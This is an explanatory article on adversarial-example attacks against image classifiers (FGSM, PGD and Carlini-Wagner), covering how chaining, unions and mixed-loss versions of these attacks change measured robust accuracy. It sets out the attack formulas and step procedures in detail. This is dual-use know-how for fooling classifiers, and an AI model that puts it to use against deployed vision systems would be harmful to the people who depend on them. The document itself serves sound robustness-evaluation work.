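# Combining the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks: what it does to a classifier's accuracy

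## What are the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack are three algorithms for making adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them. All three use the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to a small change in each pixel. Researchers published the attacks between 2014 and 2017 and still use them, mainly to measure how well a classifier holds up under attack. They also combine the attacks to try to find errors that one alone would miss. Some run one attack after another, some keep whichever attack succeeds on each image, and some mix the loss functions inside a single attack. Whether combining them works depends on how the attacks differ.

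### Classifiers, attackers and budgets

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values x, each between 0 and 1, and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. Zᵢ(x) is the logit of class i, and the model predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities pᵢ without changing their order. Most classifiers are trained by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. This loss is close to zero when p_y is close to 1, and it grows as p_y falls.

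An adversarial example for an image x is a nearby image x′ = x + δ that the model misclassifies. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes attacks that use such examples as "evasion" because the attacker changes the input to a trained model and not its training. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner are white-box attacks, which means the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. NIST's definition of a white-box attacker also includes knowledge of the training data, which these algorithms don't need. Few real attackers know that much, but NIST studies the case because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

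An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class t, which is harder because every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one. The distinction matters most when there are many classes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed by making the classifier confuse two breeds of sled dog, an example from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Making it classify a dog as an airplane takes a targeted attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats the untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

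The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are two common ways to measure how near the altered image is to the original. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attack may make, measured in the norm the experimenter has chosen.

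An attack's budget can only be interpreted if the norm is stated. A typical ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 0.031. (Papers that count pixel values from 0 to 255 write it as ε = 8.) Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so an attack that moves all of them by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the same images, which rules that change out. But the ℓ2 budget lets an attacker move a single pixel value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits, so neither set of allowed images contains the other. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best and acknowledge that none matches human perception perfectly.

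### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the idea that neural networks behave in a nearly linear way over short distances. If the loss really were a linear function of the pixels, the best use of an ℓ∞ budget would be obvious: move every pixel by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The sign of the gradient gives that direction. The untargeted attack is therefore

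x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. Implementations then clip the result so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The attack computes the gradient once, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the targeted version:

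x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

The label has changed from y to t and the plus has become a minus. The untargeted attack increases the loss on the correct class, which lowers that class's probability, while the targeted attack reduces the loss on the chosen class, which raises its probability. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the untargeted attack as undoing training and the targeted attack as taking a training step on a false pair, the image x with the label t. Papers differ in which version they give, and Carlini and Wagner give only the one with the minus sign because they consider only targeted attacks.

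FGSM can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy with little computation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and raised the error rate to 99.9% for a shallow classifier and 89.4% for a stronger network. FGSM is less effective on harder problems such as ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues report error rates of 63% to 69% for ε from 2/255 to 32/255. The sixteenfold increase in ε made little difference, probably because one long straight step soon leaves the region where the linear approximation holds. Targeted FGSM is weaker still. When Carlini and Wagner searched over ε for each ImageNet image, it reached a randomly chosen target class only 2% of the time.

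### PGD: many small steps

The natural repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recast it as projected gradient descent, a standard tool of constrained optimisation:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) )

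For a targeted attack, y again becomes t and the plus becomes a minus. The step size α is smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which replaces any image outside the budget with the nearest allowed one. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each pixel. If a pixel started at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and a step moves it to 0.54, the projection returns it to 0.53. Under the ℓ2 norm, attackers usually step along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer than that.

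PGD also begins at a random point inside the budget, whereas the basic iterative method begins at the clean image. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) distinguishes the two methods by this difference. Different starting points can produce different results, so evaluators often run the attack from several of them and count the attack on an image as successful if any run succeeds. The step size α should suit the number of steps T, and a common rule, which *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) follows, is α = 2.5ε/T. A pixel can then move 2.5ε in total, which is enough to cross the allowed range of width 2ε.

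To test how well PGD finds the worst image within the budget, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this and similar experiments, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses than PGD does. If they are right, adding more gradient attacks to PGD should not help much.

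That inference has a gap, because the experiment measured cross-entropy loss, and an attacker wants a wrong prediction. Suppose the model gives the correct class of one image a probability of 0.40 and another class 0.50. It misclassifies the image with a loss of 0.92. If it gives the correct class of a second image 0.35 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, its prediction is right, but the loss is higher, at 1.05. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would therefore rank the second image above the first.

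### Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner approached the problem from the other end. They did not fix a budget. They asked for the smallest δ such that the model predicts t and x + δ is still a valid image. An optimiser can't easily handle the condition "the model predicts t", so they looked for a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the condition holds. They tried seven candidates and settled on a margin loss, built from the difference between two logits:

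f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The inner difference is the amount by which the target class trails its strongest rival. It is positive while the attack is failing and negative once the target leads. The attack then minimises the size of the change and the margin loss together:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

For an untargeted attack, the difference becomes Z_y(x′) − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ(x′), which is how far the correct class's logit exceeds the largest other logit. The attack minimises the difference in both the targeted and untargeted versions, so they differ in which logit is subtracted. Many later papers negate the whole expression and maximise it, which is equivalent. For example, *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) writes the loss as −z_y + maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ.

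Three further parts make the method work.

The first is a change of variable that keeps the image valid. The attack writes the new image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can use any value of w. Clipping after each step would also keep pixels in range, but it interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, such as Adam, which Carlini and Wagner used.

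The Carlini-Wagner attack also has a constant c, which sets how much weight it gives to fooling the classifier relative to keeping the change small. On MNIST, values of c below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, while values above 1 always did but made a larger change than necessary. The best choice is usually the smallest c that succeeds. The attack finds it by binary search, trying a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure. In the experiments that compared the seven loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, which takes far more computation than FGSM.

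The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit should lead the highest other logit. With κ = 0, raising the target's logit stops reducing the loss once the two are equal, so the result lies almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. With κ = 50, raising it keeps reducing the loss until it leads by 50, which makes the change to the input larger and the model more confident in its mistake.

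The ℓ2 attack succeeded on all of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with target classes picked at random. The mean length of the changes was 0.33. A stored image allows only 256 levels per pixel, and rounding to those levels can spoil an attack that makes such small changes, so Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting successes. The best of the seven loss functions gave changes about a third as large as those from the worst, cross-entropy, whose gradient can nearly vanish when the model is confident.

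### A fixed budget or a smallest distance

In the terms used in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, and the original Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack. A fixed-budget attack limits the size of the perturbation to ε and either succeeds or fails on each image. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image, and returns its size. Nothing limits that size, so an effective attack succeeds on nearly every image, and an accuracy of 0% under Carlini-Wagner reveals very little about the model if the sizes aren't reported.

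The distances an attack finds can be converted into accuracies. Suppose a model classifies five images correctly, and the attack finds adversarial examples for them at ℓ2 distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2. At a budget of 0.5, the attack succeeds on the first three images, so accuracy is 40%. At a budget of 1, it is 20%. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, express this as a curve, in which the accuracy at ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each budget. The attack may have missed closer adversarial examples, so the measured distances and accuracies are upper limits on the true ones.

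Converting in the other direction is also possible but takes more work. Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM at many values of ε and kept the smallest value that succeeded, so that they could compare it with their own attack.

Many papers skip the conversion. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* plots accuracy under FGSM and PGD for ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 on MNIST, but gives the Carlini-Wagner result as a mean ℓ2 distance. This is a sensible way to report the three attacks side by side, but readers can't tell which images all three would have broken under one common limit, which is the information a combined attack needs. For example, the mean distance of the five images above is 0.54, and a reader couldn't work out the 40% from that.

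### What "CW-Linf" usually means

Carlini and Wagner also published an ℓ∞ attack, which is distinct from PGD. Like their ℓ2 attack, it looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, but it measures the change by the most altered pixel. Minimising that measure directly works badly because each step penalises only the most altered pixel, so the optimiser alternates between two pixels. The attack instead penalises every pixel change above a threshold τ, lowers τ by a tenth after each successful round, and stops when it can't lower τ any further.

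Later papers mostly use the name "Carlini-Wagner" for PGD run on the attack's margin loss within a fixed budget. Mądry and colleagues labelled this version "CW" (or "CW+" with κ = 50). Mao and colleagues describe their "CW-Linf" as ℓ∞ PGD with the loss function swapped, but their "CW-L2" still minimises distance. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the widely used AutoAttack test suite, also runs PGD "on the CW loss" under an ℓ∞ limit. By 2021 the usage was routine enough for *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) to list cross-entropy and the "CW loss" as two options for PGD's loss function.

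The step, in this usage, is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ [maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ(xₖ) − Z_y(xₖ)]) )

This version doesn't use tanh, search over c or minimise distance. A study that combines "PGD and CW" under an ℓ∞ budget has therefore most likely combined two loss functions within one algorithm. Combining PGD with the original ℓ2 attack instead joins two procedures with different aims and norms. Readers often can't tell from the label alone which of these a study did.

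### A linear example

A model small enough to check by hand shows when extra attacks can help at all. Take an image of four pixels and two classes, A and B. Let s be the logit of A minus the logit of B, so that the model predicts A whenever s is positive, and suppose

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1.5x₄ − 0.2

The image is x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) and its correct class is A. The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the model classifies it correctly.

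FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, each by 0.1, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4). The new score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the model predicts B. The score fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.5).

No ℓ∞ attack with this budget can lower the score more than FGSM does. Changing a pixel can lower the score by at most 0.1 times the absolute value of its weight, and FGSM already reaches that maximum on all four pixels. PGD's extra steps don't help, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere and every step moves toward the same corner. Switching to the margin loss doesn't help either, because with two classes that loss is −s and its gradient has the same signs as before. On a linear model, any combination of these attacks under an ℓ∞ budget therefore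 gives the same accuracy as FGSM alone.

The ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack finds a different change. The shortest route to the boundary is parallel to the weight vector and has length 0.4/√7.5, or about 0.146. FGSM's change is longer, with an ℓ2 length of 0.2, or 0.16 if ε is reduced to 0.08, the smallest value that reaches the boundary. But the Carlini-Wagner change is roughly (−0.107, +0.053, −0.027, +0.080), and its first entry exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Clipping that entry to −0.1 raises the score to about +0.013, so the model classifies the input correctly again. Anyone who uses Carlini-Wagner outputs in an ℓ∞ evaluation has to account for changes that exceed the budget and may fail once clipped.

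Real images have far more than four pixels, and in a linear model each pixel adds to the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25.

Taking more steps or adding more attacks can help only where the model is nonlinear. Mądry and colleagues found that for small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM does nearly as well as PGD. PGD does better than FGSM at larger budgets, most clearly on adversarially trained models. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs, regenerated as its weights change, so that it learns to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing weights that minimise the average of max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y), where the attack computes the maximum.

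Their CIFAR-10 model, trained this way, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, FGSM cut that to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0% and PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%. On a linear model, all three attacks would have produced the same accuracy.

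## What can it mean to combine these attacks?

A label such as "FGSM + PGD" can mean any of three procedures, which can give different accuracies on the same model. Researchers don't name these procedures consistently. Mao and colleagues call a sequence of attacks "composite" and use "ensemble" for keeping the best of several outputs. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, also use "composite adversarial attack", but for a method that mostly combines colour changes and rotations. Other authors use "hybrid" or "compound" for any of these.

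In a chained attack, each attack after the first starts from the previous attack's output. In a union of attacks, every attack starts from the original image, and the union succeeds on that image if any of them does. A mixed-loss attack is a single iterative attack that uses more than one loss function.

### Chained attacks and the budget

If A₁ and A₂ are two attacks, the chain returns

x′ = A₂(A₁(x))

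Mao and colleagues allow a chain of attacks to have any number of stages, each with its own ε and number of steps. They chain attacks because an early one can move the image close to the boundary between two classes, so that a later one needs only a small further change to cross it. The order matters because FGSM followed by PGD takes a different path from PGD followed by FGSM. Their ℓ∞ pool has six attacks plus an "identity" attack that does nothing. The number of possible chains grows quickly with the number of stages. With eight possible values for ε and eight for the number of steps, there are (8 × 8 × 7)³, or about 90 million, chains of three stages.

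The original image x plays no part in the second stage. Attack software usually measures ε from whatever image it receives, so A₂ can add a full budget of change on top of the change A₁ made. The triangle inequality, which holds for both norms, gives the limit:

‖A₂(A₁(x)) − x‖ ≤ ‖A₂(A₁(x)) − A₁(x)‖ + ‖A₁(x) − x‖ ≤ 2ε

A chain of N such stages can reach Nε.

The four-pixel linear model shows how this can mislead. If its constant is changed from −0.2 to +0.2, the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) starts with a score of 0.8. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4) and lowers the score to 0.3, so the model still classifies it correctly. Running FGSM again on that output gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5) and a score of −0.2, which is an error. Every pixel is now 0.2 from its original value, and a single FGSM step with ε = 0.2 would have produced the same image, so the error doesn't show that chaining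 is stronger than FGSM alone.

The remedy is to project each stage's output back into the budget around the original image:

x₁ = Π(A₁(x)),  x₂ = Π(A₂(x₁))

Π is the projection from PGD, always centred on x. Mao and colleagues call this re-projection. Between two stages, they check whether the accumulated change exceeds the budget for the whole chain, and clip or rescale it if it does. The last stage's output needs the same check. In the example, re-projection returns the image to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4) and the score to 0.3, which undoes the effect of the second FGSM step.

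Under the ℓ∞ norm, clipping reduces only the pixel changes that exceed the budget, while rescaling shrinks all of them in proportion. With the model's original constant, clipping the Carlini-Wagner change to a budget of 0.1 left a score of about +0.013, whereas rescaling it would leave +0.025. Clipping therefore preserves more of the attack, although both return the image to the correct class.

Where the software allows it, it is better to give every stage the original image x as well as the current one. PGD can then project around x after each step and search only among allowed images, so no final correction can undo a successful attack. If PGD is the second stage and starts from a fresh random point around x, it discards the first stage's output, and the chain is just PGD. If it instead adds random noise to the image it receives, it can disrupt the first attack's changes. A real chain therefore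 needs the random start switched off in every stage after the first.

### Chaining an ℓ∞ attack with an ℓ2 attack

Re-projection requires one norm and one ε, but FGSM and the original Carlini-Wagner attack use different norms, and Carlini-Wagner has no ε. Suppose an experimenter runs FGSM on a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, then runs an ℓ2 attack, and limits the total change to an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The FGSM change can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so re-projection shrinks it to 29% of its size, or about 2.3/255 per pixel value, before the second attack begins. If the experimenter uses the ℓ∞ budget instead, clipping reduces the ℓ2 attack's largest changes, which are the ones made where the model is most sensitive.

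Without a common budget, the result is even harder to interpret. Suppose the second attack is untargeted Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0. If FGSM has already fooled the model, the margin loss is zero and the optimal further change is zero. If FGSM has failed, Carlini-Wagner nearly always succeeds, because nothing limits how far it can move the input. The accuracy therefore ends up near zero whether or not FGSM ran first.

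The chain may even give a worse result than the Carlini-Wagner attack alone, which was designed to minimise the distance between the altered image and the original. A full FGSM change has length 1.74, which is already about five times the mean distance at which the Carlini-Wagner attack alone broke its authors' CIFAR-10 model.

Mao and colleagues avoid the mismatch by keeping ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks in separate pools and never mixing them in a norm-limited chain. One of their illustrations is a chain of FGSM, PGD and "CW-Linf", whose stages all take signed steps and share one budget.

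### What a union guarantees

A union has no accumulation problem, because every attack starts from x. It also comes with bounds that need no experiment. Let Bₖ be the set of test images that the model gets wrong after attack Aₖ, and let bₖ be the share of the test set in Bₖ. The union breaks every image that lies in at least one of these sets. Its accuracy must satisfy

1 − (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₘ) ≤ union accuracy ≤ 1 − max bₖ

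The upper bound holds because the combined set contains every Bₖ, so accuracy under the union is never higher than under the strongest single attack. The lower bound holds because the sum counts an image once for every attack that breaks it, while the union counts it only once. Accuracy under the union reaches the lower bound only when no two attacks break the same image.

If a classifier's error rates under three attacks are 5%, 8% and 10%, its accuracy under their union must therefore be between 77% and 90%. With strong attacks, the lower bound is often negative and therefore useless. Images that the model misclassifies even when clean belong to every Bₖ, so the plain sum counts them repeatedly. Counting them only once tightens the bound, and the drop from clean accuracy under the union is then at most the sum of the drops under the individual attacks.

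The range can still be wide, as it is for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 87.3% without an attack. FGSM lowered that by 31.2 points and 20 steps of PGD lowered it by 41.5, so the accuracy under a union of the two attacks would be somewhere between 14.6% and 45.8%, and only per-image results can show where. If PGD broke every image that FGSM broke, it would be 45.8%, and adding FGSM would not have lowered it further.

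The guarantee holds only for the outputs the evaluator pools, so if PGD has a random start, a new run in the union may fail on an image that an earlier run broke. It also requires the evaluator to select outputs by whether the model misclassifies them. A program that instead keeps the output with the highest cross-entropy loss may discard a successful attack, since a wrong prediction can have a lower loss than a right one.

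Random restarts of one attack also form a union, in which every member uses the same algorithm. *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the security-testing library SecML-Torch, runs PGD several times from random starts on CIFAR-10 and selects the strongest adversarial example for each image. A union of PGD and FGSM should therefore beat two runs of PGD before anyone credits the variety of attacks.

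### Ten images

Suppose a model classifies ten clean images correctly, and all the attacks below share one budget. "Carlini-Wagner" here means the fixed-budget version.

| Attack | Images broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1–4 | 60% |
| PGD | 1–7 | 30% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1–6 and 8 | 30% |
| Union of all three | 1–8 | 20% |
| Chain of PGD then FGSM, final images only | 1–4 and 8 | 50% |
| The same chain, keeping every success | 1–8 | 20% |

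The classifier's accuracy under the union of the three attacks is 20%, ten percentage points lower than under the strongest single attack. FGSM adds nothing to the union because PGD also breaks images 1 to 4. The ten-point drop comes entirely from image 8, which Carlini-Wagner breaks and PGD doesn't.

The accuracies under the individual attacks don't determine the accuracy under their union. If Carlini-Wagner had broken images 1 to 7, accuracy under it would still be 30%, and accuracy under the union would also be 30%. If it had broken images 1 to 4 and 8 to 10, accuracy under it would again be 30%, but accuracy under the union would be zero. Two attacks that look equally strong in a table may break nearly the same images, or may together break almost all of them.

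### Why a chain can end worse than it began

In the table's chain, PGD breaks seven images and FGSM then starts from PGD's outputs. FGSM breaks image 8 but returns images 5, 6 and 7 to the correct class, so accuracy rises from 30% after PGD to 50% at the end. This one case proves that a plain chain has no guarantee like the union's.

A later stage can undo an earlier success in at least two ways. One is overshooting. Suppose PGD has moved a pixel up by the full ε, and the gradient there points down. FGSM then moves the pixel down by the full ε, back to its original value. If that happens at every pixel, the chain returns the clean image.

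The other arises even when the later stage optimises its own objective perfectly. A stage that maximises cross-entropy may move from a misclassified image to one with a higher loss that the model classifies correctly.

The fix is to save any image that fools the model after any stage, or to pass on only the images that the model still classifies correctly. Both rules break the same images. If the first stage's outputs fool the model on the set of images C₁ and the second stage's outputs fool it on C₂, the chain now breaks C₁ ∪ C₂. In effect, the chain is a union of A₁(x) and A₂(A₁(x)), so the model's accuracy under it can't be higher than under the first stage alone.

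This guarantee is still weaker than the one for an ordinary union, because it doesn't cover A₂ run on its own from the clean image. In a chain that runs FGSM and then PGD, the FGSM step might leave image 7 at a point from which PGD can't break it. If the chain breaks only images 1 to 6, accuracy is 40% even with every success saved, while PGD alone brings it down to 30%. An evaluator who wants both guarantees also has to run each attack from the clean image and add those outputs to the pool.

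Mao and colleagues save the intermediate results of their chains and pool them. Their accuracies therefore reflect the combined effect of a chain and a union, which makes it harder to tell how much of any improvement comes from chaining.

### Mixed-loss attacks

A mixed-loss attack follows one path and produces one image. Writing L for cross-entropy and M for the margin loss maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ − Z_y, the step is

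xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ [λₖ L(xₖ, y) + (1 − λₖ) M(xₖ, y)]) )

The attack uses a weighted sum of the losses if λₖ stays fixed at, say, 0.5, and alternates between the losses if λₖ switches between 1 and 0. Every step ends with a projection back into the allowed region around x, so the perturbation stays within the budget.

This construction overlaps with the chain. If λₖ is 1 for the first 50 steps and 0 for the next 50, the attack is identical to 50 steps of PGD followed by 50 steps of fixed-budget Carlini-Wagner, provided the second stage keeps the same step size, projects around x and skips the random start. It can be accurately described as either a chain of two attacks or one attack with a loss schedule.

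The images that PGD breaks with each loss separately don't determine which images it breaks with a mixture of the two, because the mixed loss leads it along a different path. An evaluator has to run the mixed-loss attack to find out. In the ten-image example, it might break images 1 to 8 in a single run, or only 1 to 6, which both separate attacks break anyway. It could also break image 9, which neither of them breaks.

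### Joining different kinds of change

Some combined attacks make several kinds of change that no single norm describes well. An attacker might cover a corner of the image with a conspicuous patch and add a faint perturbation everywhere else. The patch is limited in area and the perturbation in magnitude, and neither limit makes sense for the other kind of change.

Hsiung and colleagues combine shifts in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast with rotation and an ordinary ℓ∞ perturbation. They apply these changes in sequence, each to the output of the one before. Each change has its own permitted interval, such as a range of angles for rotation. For the colour changes and the rotation, the attack uses a version of PGD to adjust the change's single parameter rather than individual pixels.

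Applying the same changes in a different order can produce a different image. If a pixel has the value 0.5, raising brightness by 0.1 and then multiplying contrast by 1.5 gives 0.9, while reversing the steps gives 0.85. Hsiung and colleagues therefore search for the order that raises the classifier's loss most. Compared with a random order, the learned order raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

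Accuracy can nearly always fall further under such an attack, because the attacker is allowed to change the image in more ways. Mao and colleagues give an example in which running FGSM after an attack that rotates and shifts the image produces an error rate 26% higher than an ensemble of the two. But the chain can apply both attacks to the same image, while each of the ensemble's images comes from only one of them. Part of the gain may come from this larger set of allowed images, so the example is weak evidence that chaining helps under a fixed ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget.

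### What Torchattacks' MultiAttack does

Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, has a class called MultiAttack that takes a list of attacks. Kim (2020) introduces the class as a way to combine attacks into a more powerful one, but does not say whether it builds a chain or a union.

The library's documentation suggests that the class computes a union. Torchattacks' *Wrappers* says the class runs various attacks on the same images and labels, whereas the second attack in a chain would receive different images. Its example lists two PGD attacks with identical settings and random starts. Torchattacks' *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch*, the package's download page, lists random restarts and attacking "only correct examples" as applications. Skipping images that an earlier attack has broken saves time and doesn't change the accuracy under the union. In the ten-image example, FGSM would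 run on all ten images, PGD on the six that FGSM didn't break, and Carlini-Wagner on the three still unbroken, for 19 runs instead of 30.

MultiAttack can combine attacks with different budgets. Kim's example pairs ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255 with ℓ2 PGD at 0.3. The resulting accuracy is a meaningful measure of robustness to an attacker who may use either budget, but it isn't comparable to accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD alone.

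The library's Carlini-Wagner attack is harder to combine with the others because it uses the ℓ2 norm and has no ε setting. The download page compares attacks on the first 50 CIFAR-10 test images for three published classifiers. Their accuracy was 46%, 58% and 64% under ℓ∞ PGD, and 14%, 22% and 26% under Torchattacks' Carlini-Wagner, counting successes at any distance. If an image counted as correct only when the classifier got it right under both attacks, accuracy couldn't exceed the Carlini-Wagner figures, and a reader might mistake the drop from 46% to 14% for the benefit of combining attacks. The 14% also depends on Torchattacks using a fixed c instead of running the binary search. Two other libraries' versions of the attack left the same classifier at 32%.

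*Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Strategies* (2024) used Torchattacks to combine three pairs of attacks: FGSM with PGD, FGSM with Carlini-Wagner, and PGD with Carlini-Wagner. The library's name doesn't show how the attacks were combined, because a researcher can either pass a pair to MultiAttack or run the second attack on the first one's output, each in a line or two of code. If FGSM and PGD use the same ε, MultiAttack keeps every image within ε of the original, while running one on the other's output without re-projection allows changes of up to 2ε.

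## How should accuracy after an attack be measured and read?

Studies report the effect of a single or combined attack as one of several percentages with different denominators. Clean accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Post-attack accuracy, or robust accuracy, is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly after the attack. The untargeted success rate is usually the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. The targeted success rate is the share of attacked images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

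### One attack, four percentages

Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly. After a targeted attack on those 940, the model assigns 500 to the target class and 200 to other wrong classes, and still classifies 240 correctly.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 940 / 1,000 | 94% |
| Post-attack accuracy | 240 / 1,000 | 24% |
| Untargeted success rate | 700 / 940 | 74% |
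| Targeted success rate | 500 / 940 | 53% |

Subtracting the targeted success rate from 100% overstates the model's accuracy here, because the attack also pushed 200 images into wrong classes other than the target. The subtraction gives 47%, almost double the true figure.

The untargeted rate does convert exactly:

post-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − untargeted success rate)

A second model might have a clean accuracy of 70% and an untargeted success rate of 68%. The attack succeeds less often on it than on the first model, but its post-attack accuracy is lower, at 22%.

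Papers don't all use the same denominator. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides untargeted successes by the number of initially correct images, but targeted successes by the number of all test images. The targeted formula would give 50% in the example, provided none of the other 60 images ended up in its target class. If the model had already misclassified one of those 60 as its target class, that image could count as a success without being changed.

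Ideally, robust accuracy would mean the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that computing this share exactly is usually intractable. In practice, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the term came to mean accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack. Accuracy under any such attack is an upper limit on the ideal figure. If two attacks obey the same budget on the same model and images, the lower accuracy is therefore the better estimate, which is the main reason for combining attacks.

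### What two attacks must share

A comparison between attacks has to use the same model weights, test images, norm, ε, number of steps and restarts, and rule for choosing target classes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* lists mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computational budgets as common sources of biased results.

The number of steps alone can change the measured accuracy greatly. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defence that its developers had tested with 10 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 48% after 10 steps and 0% after 100. A combined attack takes more steps than either attack in it, so 50 steps of PGD followed by 50 with the margin loss should be compared with 100 steps of PGD.

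The attacks should also follow the same rule about which image to return. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used libraries, including Torchattacks, returned its last image even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, ran PGD both ways. One of their CIFAR-10 models had an accuracy of 41.1% when PGD returned its last image and 26.4% when it returned its last successful one. A combined attack that saves every success could beat ordinary PGD by a similar margin even if adding the other attacks didn't help.

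### Giving Carlini-Wagner an accuracy figure

For attacks with no ε, such as the original Carlini-Wagner attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend either reporting the mean or median distance, or stating a distance threshold and counting any adversarial example beyond it as a failed attack.

Philippon and Gagné took the second approach. They discarded changes with an ℓ2 length above 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and above 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. The CIFAR-10 model with 41.1% accuracy under ordinary PGD had 30.5% under the thresholded Carlini-Wagner attack. The PGD figure is for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, which allows different images from the ℓ2 budget, so the lower accuracy doesn't make Carlini-Wagner the stronger algorithm.

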